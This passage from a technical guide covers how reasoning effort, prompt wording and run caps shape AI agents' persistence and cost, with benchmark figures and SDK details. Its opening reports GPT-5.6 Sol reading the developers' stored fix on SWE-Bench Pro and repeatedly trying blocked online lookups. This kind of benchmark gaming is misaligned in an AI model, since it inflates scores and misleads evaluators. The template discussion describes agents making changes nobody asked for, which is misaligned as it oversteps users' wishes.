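High effort can also look better than it is when the model can find the answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, the project's stored history could contain the original developers' fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at `xhigh`, while its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, the success rate was 59.1% at both levels. At `xhigh`, the model still tried to look up answers online in 68.2% of tasks, so some of the extra effort went into blocked searches.

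### Where other measurements disagree

Sun and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of effort levels, testing eight models on two agent benchmarks and two sets of exam questions. The highest level usually did best on the exam questions, but the agent results were less consistent. The table shows some of the agent results, including those from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line.

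| Model | Benchmark | Low | High | Top level tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Terminal-Bench | 49.4% | 62.9% | 70.8% (xhigh) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% (xhigh) |
| Kimi K3 | Terminal-Bench | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% (max) |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 54.5% | 52.3% | 70.5% (max) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 56.8% | 47.7% | 50.0% (xhigh) |
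| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 25.0% | 45.5% | 54.5% (max) |

Kimi K3 scored 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro at max effort than at high, whereas Zeng and colleagues found no gain from the same increase. One likely reason is that their tasks were easier. In their pruning test, Kimi K3 solved 89.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with nothing deleted, which left little room for improvement.

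Chance is another possible reason. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once at each effort level. The 18-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro amounts to eight of 44 tasks, and the loss on Terminal-Bench to seven of 89. Every model also failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest. When the researchers ran another benchmark four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict, so they don't show that more thinking made those tasks harder.

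Identical runs can produce very different scores. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis in particle physics, includes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on one task, with three runs at each of four effort levels. At low effort, no run scored more than 11% of an expert's reference analysis. The averages at medium, high and max were 36%, 49% and 38%, but the three medium runs ranged from 8% to 89%. Raising effort above low was clearly worthwhile. The runs were too few and too varied to rank the other three levels, although max cost $69 per run on average and medium $34.

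Easy tasks can make extra effort look useless. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the core of a business-management program at five effort levels. It earned full marks at every level, while the cost rose from $1.00 at low to $4.79 at max. According to the paper, this result doesn't show that effort doesn't matter, because no level could have scored higher.

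Limits on a run can make high effort look harmful. The scoring rules for SWE-Bench Pro count a correct solution as a failure if the run cost more than $5, and Terminal-Bench tasks have time limits. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (Mia and Amini, 2026) reports an extreme case with small models limited to 4,096 tokens per answer. On 165 research tasks, Phi-4-reasoning reached the limit 164 times and left 130 answers incomplete. However, the experiment compares models, not effort levels.

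Not every result fits these explanations. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports tests on ten legal tasks in which GPT-5.5 improved from medium to high and then got worse at `xhigh`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at medium than at low or high, and only max beat medium, by a small margin. On a few tasks, accuracy at the top level was less than half that at medium. The paper attributes this to extra reasoning that entrenched a wrong approach. That explanation is plausible for legal analysis, where an agent may have no test that would reveal the mistake, but ten tasks are too few to settle it.

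Higher effort may also improve only some aspects of the work. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compares two programming agents on building statistical models. Higher effort clearly increased their token use, but performance appeared to improve on only some measures.

Higher reasoning effort brought modest gains in teamwork. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested six models at the lightest reasoning setting available and at high effort. High effort added at most 5.7 points out of 100, whereas models of nearly equal general ability differed by up to 11 points. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, rose from 76.6 to 82.2.

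Older results were often less favourable. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that higher effort did not improve accuracy in most of its comparisons, which covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. Those models came out before developers described effort as a control over the whole run, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

### Starting low and trying again

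If extra effort helps only some tasks, an operator would want to use it only on those. Sun and colleagues first asked models to choose their own effort level from the task description, but the models' choices did not consistently beat random ones.

A simpler method worked better. The agent starts at its lowest reasoning level, and the harness tries again at the highest level only if an outside check finds that the first attempt failed. For every model and benchmark, this method solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level. With GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, it raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Four of the eight models became more expensive on that benchmark, because the operator pays for both attempts whenever the first one fails. Part of the gain may come simply from having a second attempt, which a single run at the highest level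 doesn't get.

The comparison changes again if the user's waiting time is counted. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and assumed that the user does nothing else while the model generates text. On these assumptions, GPT-5.6 Sol's run at `xhigh` costs $4.62 instead of $1.24, and the method's saving for that model on Terminal-Bench rises from 17.4% to 26.3%. Someone who works on other things in the meantime would save less.

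In these experiments, retries depended on the results of the benchmark's tests. An operator whose agent fixes failing tests can use the project's tests in much the same way. A legal memo may have no automatic check, so a person would have to read the first attempt to decide whether a second is worth paying for.

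## How do written instructions make an agent more or less persistent?

An operator can also use plain language to tell an agent when to stop searching, when to carry on and when to make an assumption instead of asking. These instructions usually go in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's request. They are easy to change. Developers have published much advice about them since 2025, but measurements of its effects are much harder to find.

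### Agentic eagerness

OpenAI's GPT-5 guide, from August 2025, gave the first full account of how written instructions affect an agent's persistence. OpenAI uses the term "agentic eagerness" for the balance between acting on initiative and waiting for explicit guidance. A more eager agent searches more widely, makes more tool calls and returns control to the user less often.

By default, GPT-5 gathers information thoroughly before it acts, which makes a correct answer more likely but takes time. OpenAI offers developers one prompt template that makes the agent less persistent and another that makes it more persistent. It recommends lowering the effort setting with the first and raising it with the second. A developer who follows this advice changes both the prompt and the effort setting, so any difference in the agent's behaviour could come from either.

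### Stopping a search early

The restraining template limits exploration, which OpenAI calls context gathering. It sets out a procedure:

1. Start with a broad search, then run several narrower ones in parallel. Read the top results of each and don't repeat a query.
2. Stop once you can name the exact content to change, or once about 70% of the top results point to the same area.
3. If the results conflict or the scope is unclear, run one more batch of refined searches, then go ahead.
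4. Make a minimal plan and complete the task. Search again only if a check fails or something new and unknown turns up.

The model has to estimate the 70% from the results it has read, since no software calculates it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* has a revised version without the percentage, in which the agent may act once it can name the files to change, reproduce a failing test or point with high confidence to where the bug is. This version also suggests four to eight search queries, with the top three to five results from each, or 12 to 40 in all.

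The strictest template sets a maximum of two tool calls. The troubleshooting guide's equivalent allows two calls per request "unless new information makes more strictly necessary", so the model has to judge whether a third is justified.

### Permission to be wrong

OpenAI advises developers who limit an agent to include an "escape hatch", a clause that lets the model proceed while still uncertain. In the two-call template, this clause is an instruction to answer quickly "even if it might not be fully correct".

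If a prompt limits tool calls without a clause allowing uncertain answers, the agent may be unable to both stay within the limit and be sure its answer is correct. After two calls it may have a likely answer but no proof, while the rest of the prompt, and probably its training, favour a correct one. It might make a third call anyway, or use a lot of reasoning tokens on a question that one more file would settle. The clause puts speed above certainty, so the agent can give a probable answer.

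The drawback is that an unchecked answer can look just like a checked one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* has wording that would help. If the agent has to proceed without information it needs, it should label its assumptions and choose an action the user can reverse.

### Carrying on without asking

OpenAI's "persistence" template tells the agent to keep working until it is sure that it has completely resolved the request. When uncertain, the agent should work out the most reasonable approach and continue. It should act on the most reasonable assumption without asking the user to confirm it, and record that assumption for the user to read afterwards.

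Like the two-call template, the persistence template permits the agent to proceed under uncertainty, but it does so to keep the agent working rather than to stop it searching. The stated justification is that the agent "can always adjust later", which is true of most file edits but not of a payment.

In its prompt for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tells the agent that the user is very patient, that it can make any number of tool calls and that it must be 100% certain before it finishes. These instructions suit a benchmark, where hidden tests decide the score and nobody is waiting. A company that used the same prompt in a product for quick edits would pay for far more checking than most of its users want.

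### One task under both templates

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to shorten a product's sign-in timeout from 60 minutes to 30. The website's timeout is in a settings file. The mobile app has a separate timeout, which its code calls "token lifetime", so a search for "timeout" doesn't find it.

The agent might begin with the same searches under either template and find that eight of the top ten results are in the folder that handles website sessions, but the runs diverge after that.

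| Stage | Restraining template | Persistence template |
|---|---|---|
| After the first searches | Stops searching, because most results agree and it can name the line to change | Keeps reading to find out what else controls sign-in |
| Mobile setting | Never finds it | Finds it and assumes that the user meant both |
| Changes | Website only | Website and mobile app |
| Checks | Runs the website's tests | Runs the tests for both |
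| Final reply | Reports the new website timeout | Reports both timeouts and the assumption |

If the user meant the whole product, the restrained agent has left the job incomplete, and the website's tests still pass. If the user meant only the website, the persistent agent has changed something it shouldn't have, and the user has to notice the recorded assumption to undo the change. The 70% rule doesn't prevent the first mistake, because it measures how far the results agree with one another, and the mobile setting was not among those results.

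With the two-call limit, the agent might search once, read the settings file and have no calls left. The edit probably doesn't count toward the limit, since the template is labelled as a rule for context gathering, but OpenAI doesn't say so. An operator who sets a limit like this should state which calls it covers.

### Cursor's over-searching agent

Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release and found that one of its older instructions had become counterproductive. The instruction told the agent to be thorough, to make sure it had the full picture before replying, and to use extra tool calls or clarifying questions as needed. Earlier models had needed it, but GPT-5 already gathered information without it. On small tasks, the instruction often made GPT-5 search repeatedly when it had enough information to answer.

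Cursor removed the word "maximize" from the heading of that part of the prompt and softened the language about thoroughness. In the new version, the agent should gather more information if it has made an edit that may only partly satisfy the request and isn't confident in the result. It should also prefer finding an answer itself to asking the user.

The old instruction gave the agent no clear point at which to stop searching, because another file could nearly always add context. The new one tells it to search further when it is unsure about a particular edit. According to OpenAI, Cursor then saw GPT-5 make better decisions about when to search, without losing autonomy. OpenAI gives no figures, and Cursor changed the heading, tone and condition together, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

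### Contradictory instructions

Conflicting instructions can also make an agent slower. OpenAI says GPT-5 follows prompts so closely that it uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile a contradiction rather than picking one instruction at random.

OpenAI's example is a prompt for an assistant that schedules medical appointments. One rule forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent. Another requires the assistant to give urgent patients the earliest slot that day without contacting them first. The model has to work out which rule takes priority, and it can't find the answer by calling a tool. The rules also conflict in emergencies, when one requires the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else and another requires it to direct the patient to call 911 immediately.

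OpenAI resolves the first conflict by having the assistant book the slot after informing the patient, and the second by adding an exception to the lookup rule. But informing a patient isn't the same as getting their consent, so the corrected prompt may still contain a conflict.

Rules about persistence can easily conflict. If a prompt says never to guess, never to ask and never to make more than two calls, the agent has no permitted move when two calls don't settle the question. OpenAI's prompt for Terminal-Bench tells GPT-5 to end only when it is sure, but it also says that efficiency is key because time is limited. An agent can follow both instructions on an easy task, but on a hard one it has to decide which matters more.

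OpenAI's troubleshooting guide lists conflicting instructions among the usual causes of overthinking, along with an effort setting that is too high and a prompt that doesn't define when the task is done. It also describes a rare fault in which GPT-5 calls a tool with a long string of repeated garbage. In the cases OpenAI examined, the cause was always a contradiction between separate sections of the prompt.

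### How the advice changed with the models

Later models had different habits, so developers had to correct for different things.

| Model | Habit the developer describes | Suggested correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Searches too much, or defers too readily to the user | Early-stop criteria or the persistence template |
| GPT-5.1 | May end long tasks early | Stress persistence and completeness |
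| GPT-5.4 | May finish after covering only part of a task | List every item and account for each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Explores widely before acting | Replace general calls for thoroughness with specific ones |
| Claude Opus 5 | Checks too much when told to verify, and may expand the task | Remove verification instructions and state the scope |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stops to ask, and tests small changes too broadly | Encourage action, but limit repeated testing |

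For GPT-5.1, OpenAI suggested telling the agent to be "extremely biased for action". If the user asks whether to make a change and the agent thinks the answer is yes, it should make the change. This confuses persistence with permission to act, since a user who asks a question may only want an answer. The GPT-5.4 template makes exceptions for questions about the code, requests for a plan and brainstorming. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises that an agent asked to explain, review or diagnose something should report back without making changes.

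OpenAI's GPT-5.4 guide also deals more directly with unfinished work, through a "completeness contract" that instructs the agent to work out how many items to expect, track those it has processed and mark any it can't complete as blocked. If a user asks for 60 invoices to be checked and the tool returns 20 at a time, an agent that reports its findings after the first page has covered a third of the task. "Keep going until the task is done" leaves the agent to decide what done means, but under the contract it can compare the number of invoices processed with the number expected.

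OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it. It reserves words such as "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions. For judgement calls, such as whether to search again, it suggests decision rules. Its example for ordinary questions starts with one broad search and allows another only for specific reasons, such as a missing fact or a request for a comprehensive list. Improving the phrasing of an answer doesn't justify another search. OpenAI calls this rule a retrieval budget, although the rule sets no maximum number of searches.

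Under another GPT-5.5 rule, the agent should use the fewest useful rounds of tool calls, but correctness takes priority. The two-call template for GPT-5 put speed first. Neither order is right for every product, so an operator who borrows a template should check which one it uses.

### The guides of autumn 2026

GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier OpenAI models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and OpenAI warns that it may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. The suggested prompts tell it to treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as instructions to do the work, and not to save time or tokens by settling for a partial solution.

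Astra also tends to test small changes more broadly than they require. OpenAI's instruction for this is to run the appropriate tests and repeat or extend them only if a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern justifies it. Simply telling Astra to be more persistent might reduce interruptions but increase unnecessary testing.

Astra is also more sensitive to instructions in files it reads during a run, including skills, which are files of guidance for particular kinds of task. If that guidance is unclear or conflicts with other instructions, the agent may pause before finishing the work. OpenAI suggests telling it to name the file and quote the instruction when it pauses, which makes the conflict easier to find.

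Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also offers two opposite templates. One tells Claude to make changes by default and infer what the user most likely wants, and the other tells it to research and recommend until the user clearly asks for changes. Anthropic advises developers to tone down emphatic instructions written for older models. A line such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." may once have been necessary, but it can make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often.

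Some Claude models can track how much of their context window is left, and may try to finish early as it runs out. This is unnecessary if the harness will summarize the conversation and let the run continue. Anthropic's sample prompt explains that the harness will do this, then tells the agent never to stop a task early because of the remaining context.

Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* therefore recommends deleting instructions to verify or double-check, and says this saves tokens with no loss of quality. For most other Claude models, Anthropic still recommends asking for a final check against stated criteria. A company that runs several models from one shared prompt can't follow both pieces of advice.

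Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* tells developers that their Fable 5 prompts should work well without changes.

### Changing the wording or the effort

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 guide describes effort as a "last-mile" control. OpenAI advises developers to add the completeness contract, a final check of the result, and a rule to keep using tools until the task is complete and the result passes that check before they raise effort. It says these additions often recover much of the performance teams seek from higher effort, but gives no comparison to support this.

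Anthropic's advice varies by model. If Opus 4.6 explores too much, Anthropic recommends rewriting the instructions that encourage it, and lowering effort only if that fails. If Opus 4.7 reasons too shallowly, it recommends raising effort first. For Opus 5, it describes the low and medium effort settings as the main way to control cost and response time, wherever quality holds.

Much of the disagreement may arise because each piece of advice is meant to solve a different problem. If an agent keeps missing the second page of invoices, an instruction can address that mistake directly, whereas higher effort might only make the agent study the first page more carefully. If the agent's work is shallow in many unrelated ways, raising the effort setting is simpler than writing a rule for each fault. The two controls also interact. OpenAI found that GPT-5's tendency to defer to the user was easier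 to correct at `low` effort or above, and warns that on GPT-5.5 higher effort combined with weak stopping criteria can lead to unnecessary searching.

Some early stops are unrelated to either control. An agent may write a progress update before it finishes, and OpenAI's newer models can label these updates to distinguish them from final answers. If the developer's software drops the label when it sends the conversation back to the model, later updates may be mistaken for final answers.

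### What the developers have measured

Most of this advice comes from developers' experience with their own models and customers, and they publish few numbers. The clearest figures are in OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6. In a sample of internal coding-agent runs, versions with leaner system prompts scored roughly 10–15% better, used 41–66% fewer tokens in total and cost 33–67% less. OpenAI describes these ranges as directional.

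They measure the effect of removing clutter, such as repeated instructions and unnecessary examples, and don't isolate the effect of instructions about persistence. Some of the saving may also come simply from having a shorter system prompt, because every request includes it again.

Anthropic made a similar change to its own product, removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Anthropic evidently thought these models didn't need most of the old text, but the size of the cut doesn't show what effect any particular instruction had.

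In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Alberti, of the software company Cognition, describes asking Claude Fable 5 to keep working until he woke up. It worked for eight hours and made real progress, which he hadn't seen before. A one-sentence request can be followed by a long run, but the agent might have worked just as long without it, and Alberti himself credits the model.

A direct test would give one model the same tasks with the restraining template, with the persistence template and with neither, at two or more effort levels. Counting successes, tool calls, tokens and questions to the user would show how much the wording affects the results at each level. Operators can run a smaller version on their own agents by following OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which is to start from a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions at a time and repeat the same tests.

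## How can an operator cap a whole run?

Effort settings and written instructions influence how long an agent works, but neither guarantees that it will stop. Avilla (2026) points out in *Budgets*, a guide for developers on Anthropic's platform, that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost". A coding agent can retry an unreliable test all night, and the operator may not find out until the invoice arrives. To prevent this, software has to count something, such as turns or dollars, and stop the run at a set limit.

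Operators usually get such limits from the kit they build the agent with. Besides Anthropic's Agent SDK, popular kits include the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain's open-source libraries.

| Limit | What it counts | What happens at the limit | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per request | Thinking, text and tool calls in one response | The server cuts the response off | An incomplete response |
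| Turns | Rounds of the loop | The harness stops calling the model | The conversation and any changes to files, but usually no final reply |
| Money | Estimated or list price of the whole run | The harness or server sends no more requests | The same as for turns |
| Elapsed time | Seconds, often for a single tool call | The harness gives up on the call | The conversation, with an error in place of the result |

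None of these limits undoes what the agent has already done. If a run ends after the agent has renamed a function in three of the five files that use it, the code stays broken until someone finishes the renaming.

The cap on output tokens has the narrowest scope because it applies to each request separately. Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends a cap of at least 64,000 tokens at `xhigh` or `max` effort. With a 64,000-token cap, a run of 50 requests could generate almost 3.2 million tokens without reaching the cap.

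### Turns and tool calls

When a run in the Agent SDK reaches its turn cap, the program gets an error code, the cost so far, the number of turns and a session ID. The operator needs the ID to resume the session, which restores the record of everything the agent has read and done. Anthropic uses a cap of 30 turns in a sample program that fixes a bug.

OpenAI's SDK caps a run at ten turns by default and, since version 0.16.0, lets the operator remove the cap. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run that exceeds the cap raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` exception. Ten turns are plenty for the test-fixing run but too few for a task that needs dozens of sequential tool calls.

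In a post on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer describes catching this exception but being unable to retrieve work that the agent seemed to have completed. According to OpenAI's reference documentation, the exception can carry a record of the run, including the model's responses, in a field called `run_data`. The operator can also have the SDK return a reply written in advance instead of raising the exception, such as OpenAI's sample reply, which asks the user to narrow the request. The user then gets an answer, but it can't describe what the agent found.

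LangChain lets the operator cap tool calls instead of turns. The two counts differ because the model can request several calls in one turn. The test-fixing run took five calls in three turns: a test run, two file reads, an edit and another test run. The operator chooses what happens to calls beyond the limit:

- **Continue** (the default): the harness refuses the extra calls with an error message, and the model decides when to end the run.
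- **End:** the harness stops the run at once and adds a message that explains why.
- **Error:** the harness raises an exception.

With a cap of three tool calls, the test-fixing agent would run the tests and read both files, and then the harness would refuse its edit. Under the default behaviour, the agent could still explain the bug to the user. But the model could also keep requesting calls that the harness refuses, and each attempt costs money. LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* prevents this by capping calls to the model.

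LangChain can keep either count for a single run or for a whole thread, a conversation that may contain many runs. With a thread-wide cap, the user can't get a fresh allowance by typing "continue".

LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as a graph of steps, limits the total number of steps in a run. A run that reaches the limit ends in an error, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how to avoid the error by having the developer's program check how many steps remain and return the results so far before it reaches the limit.

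### Money

The Agent SDK's dollar cap ends a run once the estimated cost reaches the limit. According to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, the SDK calculates this estimate locally from a price list bundled with it, so the estimate can be wrong if prices have changed. The cap can also end a run that adds nothing to the bill, because Claude Code can calculate the same estimate for people on a fixed-price subscription, according to *Claude Code Exceeded USD Budget on Max?*, a blog post by the software vendor Aident.

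A run can cost slightly more than its cap, because the response that crosses the limit still counts. Resuming a session also starts a new allowance, so an operator who sets a $5 cap and resumes the session twice could spend about $15.

In Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the agent loop for the operator and enforces a dollar cap on its own servers. Anthropic's *Session budgets* explains that the platform adds up the list price of the tokens, $10 per 1,000 web searches and $0.08 per hour of running time, and checks the total before each request to the model. The request that crosses the limit still finishes, so a session with a 50-cent cap might stop at 53 cents. If several agents work in parallel, each can overshoot by one request.

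A session that reaches this cap pauses instead of ending in an error. It keeps its history and working files, and resumes automatically if the operator raises the cap. While paused, it accepts the results of tool calls already under way but rejects new messages. The model also can't write a summary, because that would take another request, so the operator may have to read the history to decide whether the remaining work is worth more money.

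By contrast, the version of *Running agents* on OpenAI's developer site classes reaching the turn limit as a failure. It treats a run as paused only in cases such as waiting for a person's approval.

OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 22, 2026 announces hard monthly spending limits for an organization or project. Once spending reaches the limit, further requests return an error. The limit protects the company's budget, but one runaway agent could use up the money meant for every other agent in the project.

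### Subagents

An agent can start subagents, which are separate agents that each work on part of the task and return only a final message. One tool call by the main agent can therefore lead to many subagent turns, so a cap on the main agent's turns is a poor guide to the run's total cost. Subagents can also start their own subagents. If every agent starts three, three layers of subagents contain 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 agents.

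Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes limits on this growth. By default, the Agent SDK allows three layers of subagents and 20 running at once. The dollar cap covers their spending as well as the main agent's. When total spending reaches the cap, the SDK blocks new subagents, stops those still working in the background and ends the run.

The operator can also give each subagent its own turn cap. If a subagent reaches its cap, the SDK marks the unfinished output as partial and returns it to the main agent, which can resume the subagent or use the partial output. Anthropic considers limits on delegation most important with Opus 5, which starts subagents more readily than earlier models.

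### Elapsed time

OpenAI added time limits for individual tool calls to its Agents SDK in version 0.9.0. If a tool takes too long, the model by default receives an error as the result and can try something else. The operator can have the SDK raise an exception instead.

An operator can limit the whole run by starting the agent with an operating-system command such as `timeout`, which stops a program after a set time. This may stop the harness before it reports what the agent did or spent. A dollar cap can't replace a time limit, because a full day of running time in Managed Agents adds only $1.92 to a session's cost, not counting tokens.

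### Task budgets

A model usually gets no warning that it is approaching a hard limit, but Anthropic's task budgets provide one. The operator sets a token budget for the whole loop, including thinking, tool calls, tool results and replies, and the server inserts a running countdown into the conversation. The model can use the countdown to prioritize its work and finish with a summary before the tokens run out.

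In Anthropic's example, an operator gives Claude 100,000 tokens to check a software project for security problems.

| Turn | New text | Tokens counted | Tokens left | Input sent (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 tokens of thinking and a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 | 20 |
| 2 | A 2,800-token tool result, then 4,000 tokens of thinking and another call | 6,800 | 88,200 | 7,800 |
| 3 | A 1,200-token tool result, then a 6,000-token report | 7,200 | 81,000 | 13,000 |

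The harness resends the whole conversation with each request, but the countdown subtracts each piece of text only once. The 5,000 tokens from the first turn are also in the input for the second and third turns, but they don't reduce the budget again. The agent finishes with 81,000 tokens left.

This makes a task budget an unreliable measure of cost on long runs, because the operator does pay for the repeated text, though at a lower rate if it is cached. If each of a hundred turns added 2,000 tokens, the run would use 200,000 tokens of the budget, but the harness would send about 10.1 million.

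A new message from the user starts a new budget, unless the message also contains tool results. For now, any earlier conversation still in the context counts against the new budget, so a follow-up request late in a long conversation may start with much less than the full amount.

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that only the model receives the countdown. An operator who wants to track token use has to add up the tokens separately.

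### Summaries in the middle of a run

If Anthropic's server summarizes the conversation during a run, the countdown continues from where it was. If the operator's own software replaces old messages with a summary, the server has no record of the tokens those messages used, and the countdown would return to the full amount. To prevent this, the operator has to send the remainder with the next request and every later one. In Anthropic's example, the removed messages had used 45,000 of 128,000 tokens, so the remainder is 83,000.

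The operator should subtract tokens only for messages that are no longer in the conversation. Suppose the program for the security check sent a remainder of 95,000 in the second turn along with the full history. The server would count the first 5,000 tokens again, and the turn would end with about 83,200 tokens left instead of 88,200. If the program kept doing this, the model would finish well before it had used its allowance. Sending a different number each time also prevents the server from reusing the cached text that comes after the number.

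### Budgets that are too small

A task budget is advisory, so the model can overrun it. According to Anthropic, this may happen when stopping partway through an action would cause more trouble than finishing it. For instance, an agent halfway through renaming a function has good reason to update the remaining files.

The model also can't know exactly how much text a tool will return. The security check used 19,000 tokens, which would just fit within a budget of 20,000. If the first tool had returned 6,000 tokens instead of 2,800, the same work would have taken 22,200.

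In its June documentation, Anthropic warned about budgets that are clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task that takes hours. Claude may decline the task, reduce it drastically or stop early with a partial result, rather than attempt work it can't finish. A user who doesn't know about the budget could easily mistake this for a safety refusal or a lack of ability. Anthropic advised operators to raise the budget before looking for other causes.

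The November version of the documentation doesn't include this warning, and it isn't clear whether newer models behave differently. The server still accepts budgets as low as 20,000 tokens, so it may accept a budget that is far too small for the task.

Adaptive thinking also decreases as the budget runs down. This leaves more tokens for the final report, but it could hurt the result if the hardest step comes last, such as finding out why a fix broke something else.

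### Sizing a budget from past runs

Anthropic advises operators to run a representative set of tasks without a budget and record how many tokens each one uses. The total for a run is the model's output plus the tool results. For the security check, that is 15,000 + 4,000 = 19,000 tokens. Counting only the output would underestimate the total by 21%, and by more for an agent that mostly reads files.

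The suggested starting point is the 99th percentile, the amount that 99% of runs stay within. Suppose an operator measures 200 runs and gets these invented results:

| Possible budget | Tokens | Runs that needed more |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 40,000 | 100 |
| 90th percentile | 95,000 | 20 |
| 99th percentile | 180,000 | 2 |
| Longest run | 600,000 | 0 |

Half of the tasks needed more than 40,000 tokens, so a budget of that size would be too small for them even though it covers a typical task. The operator would start at 180,000, repeat the tasks and compare the success rate and token use with the original runs. If the results were just as good, the next test could use 140,000.

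It helps to read the longest runs before calculating the percentile, especially in a small sample. If the agent used 600,000 tokens because it kept retrying a command that could never work, the limit should prevent that run, and its token count is a poor guide to how much the task needs. With only 50 runs, the 99th percentile is close to the longest run, so one such failure could determine the budget. An agent that handles both small edits and large migrations probably needs a separate budget for each.

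### Pairing a budget with a hard limit

An operator can cap a run and still give the model a chance to finish properly by combining an advisory budget with a hard limit. With only the advisory budget, an agent that misjudges its progress could continue long after the countdown reaches zero. A hard limit prevents this, but on its own it could stop the agent in the middle of a repair, before it has written a report.

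Anthropic suggests combining a task budget with `max_tokens`. This stops a single runaway response but not an agent that keeps making short requests, so the operator also needs to cap the turns or cost of the whole run.

The hard limit should be well above the budget, or it may end the run while the model is writing its summary. In the invented example, suppose runs of about 180,000 tokens take 60 turns and cost $3. Caps of 90 turns and $4.50 would allow a moderate overrun and still stop an endless loop.

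As of November 2026, task budgets are in beta. They work with Claude Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onward, Opus models from 4.7 onward, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but not with Sonnet 5. The cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft support them on some of these models.

Task budgets are available through the Messages API, the interface that developers' programs use to call Claude. They don't work in Claude Code, Anthropic's Cowork or Managed Agents, so an operator can't combine one with the dollar cap on a Managed Agents session. A developer who writes an agent loop on the Messages API also has to program the turn and dollar caps.

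## Do agents use a budget well when they can see it?

A countdown such as Anthropic's shows a model how much of its budget remains, but the model still has to use that information well. An agent could search more widely while it has plenty left, for example, and settle on its best answer when it has nearly run out. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that agents do this to some extent, but they also use more of their budget than they should and are poor at judging how much more a task will need.

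### Accuracy under a cap

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, set out the problem formally for agents that search the web. The agent has *K* tools, and the operator allows at most *b*ᵢ calls to tool *i* on each question. The aim is to find the way of working, *π*, that answers the most questions correctly within those limits:

maximise over *π*: E[1{*ŷ*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)}], subject to *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every tool *i* and every question *x*

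Here *ŷ*(*x*) is the agent's answer to question *x*, *y*(*x*) is the correct answer and *c*ᵢ(*x*) is the number of calls the agent made to tool *i*. The term in braces is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average, E, is the accuracy. The limit applies to each question separately, so an agent can't use calls saved on an easy question for a harder one.

The budget is only a ceiling, and an agent may spend far less. Liu and colleagues therefore measure cost separately:

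*C*(*x*) = *C*_token(*x*) + Σ *c*ᵢ(*x*)*P*ᵢ

The first term is the price of the tokens, and *P*ᵢ is the price of one call to tool *i*. In their experiments, each search query or page visit cost $0.001, and tokens cost whatever the model's developer charged. They capped calls rather than tokens because calls limit how much outside information an agent can get, and because the number of tokens a multi-step task will need is hard to predict.

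### Budget Tracker

Their simplest method, Budget Tracker, is an addition to the prompt and needs no training. At the start of a run, it gives the model rules for four levels of remaining budget:

| Budget left | Searches at a time | Pages to open | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | Up to 2–3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 refined queries | 1–2 | Fill the main gaps |
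| 10–30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one critical fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1, only if essential | 1, only if essential | Answer, or return "None" if still unsure |

After each tool result, the tracker adds a line showing how many calls to each tool the model has used and how many remain. The model also receives advice, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the advice from that of the counts. An operator who copied only the counter might see less benefit.

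Liu and colleagues tested the tracker on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. The comparison agent used ReAct, a standard form of the agent loop, without the tracker. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Agent | Cap per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
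| ReAct | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
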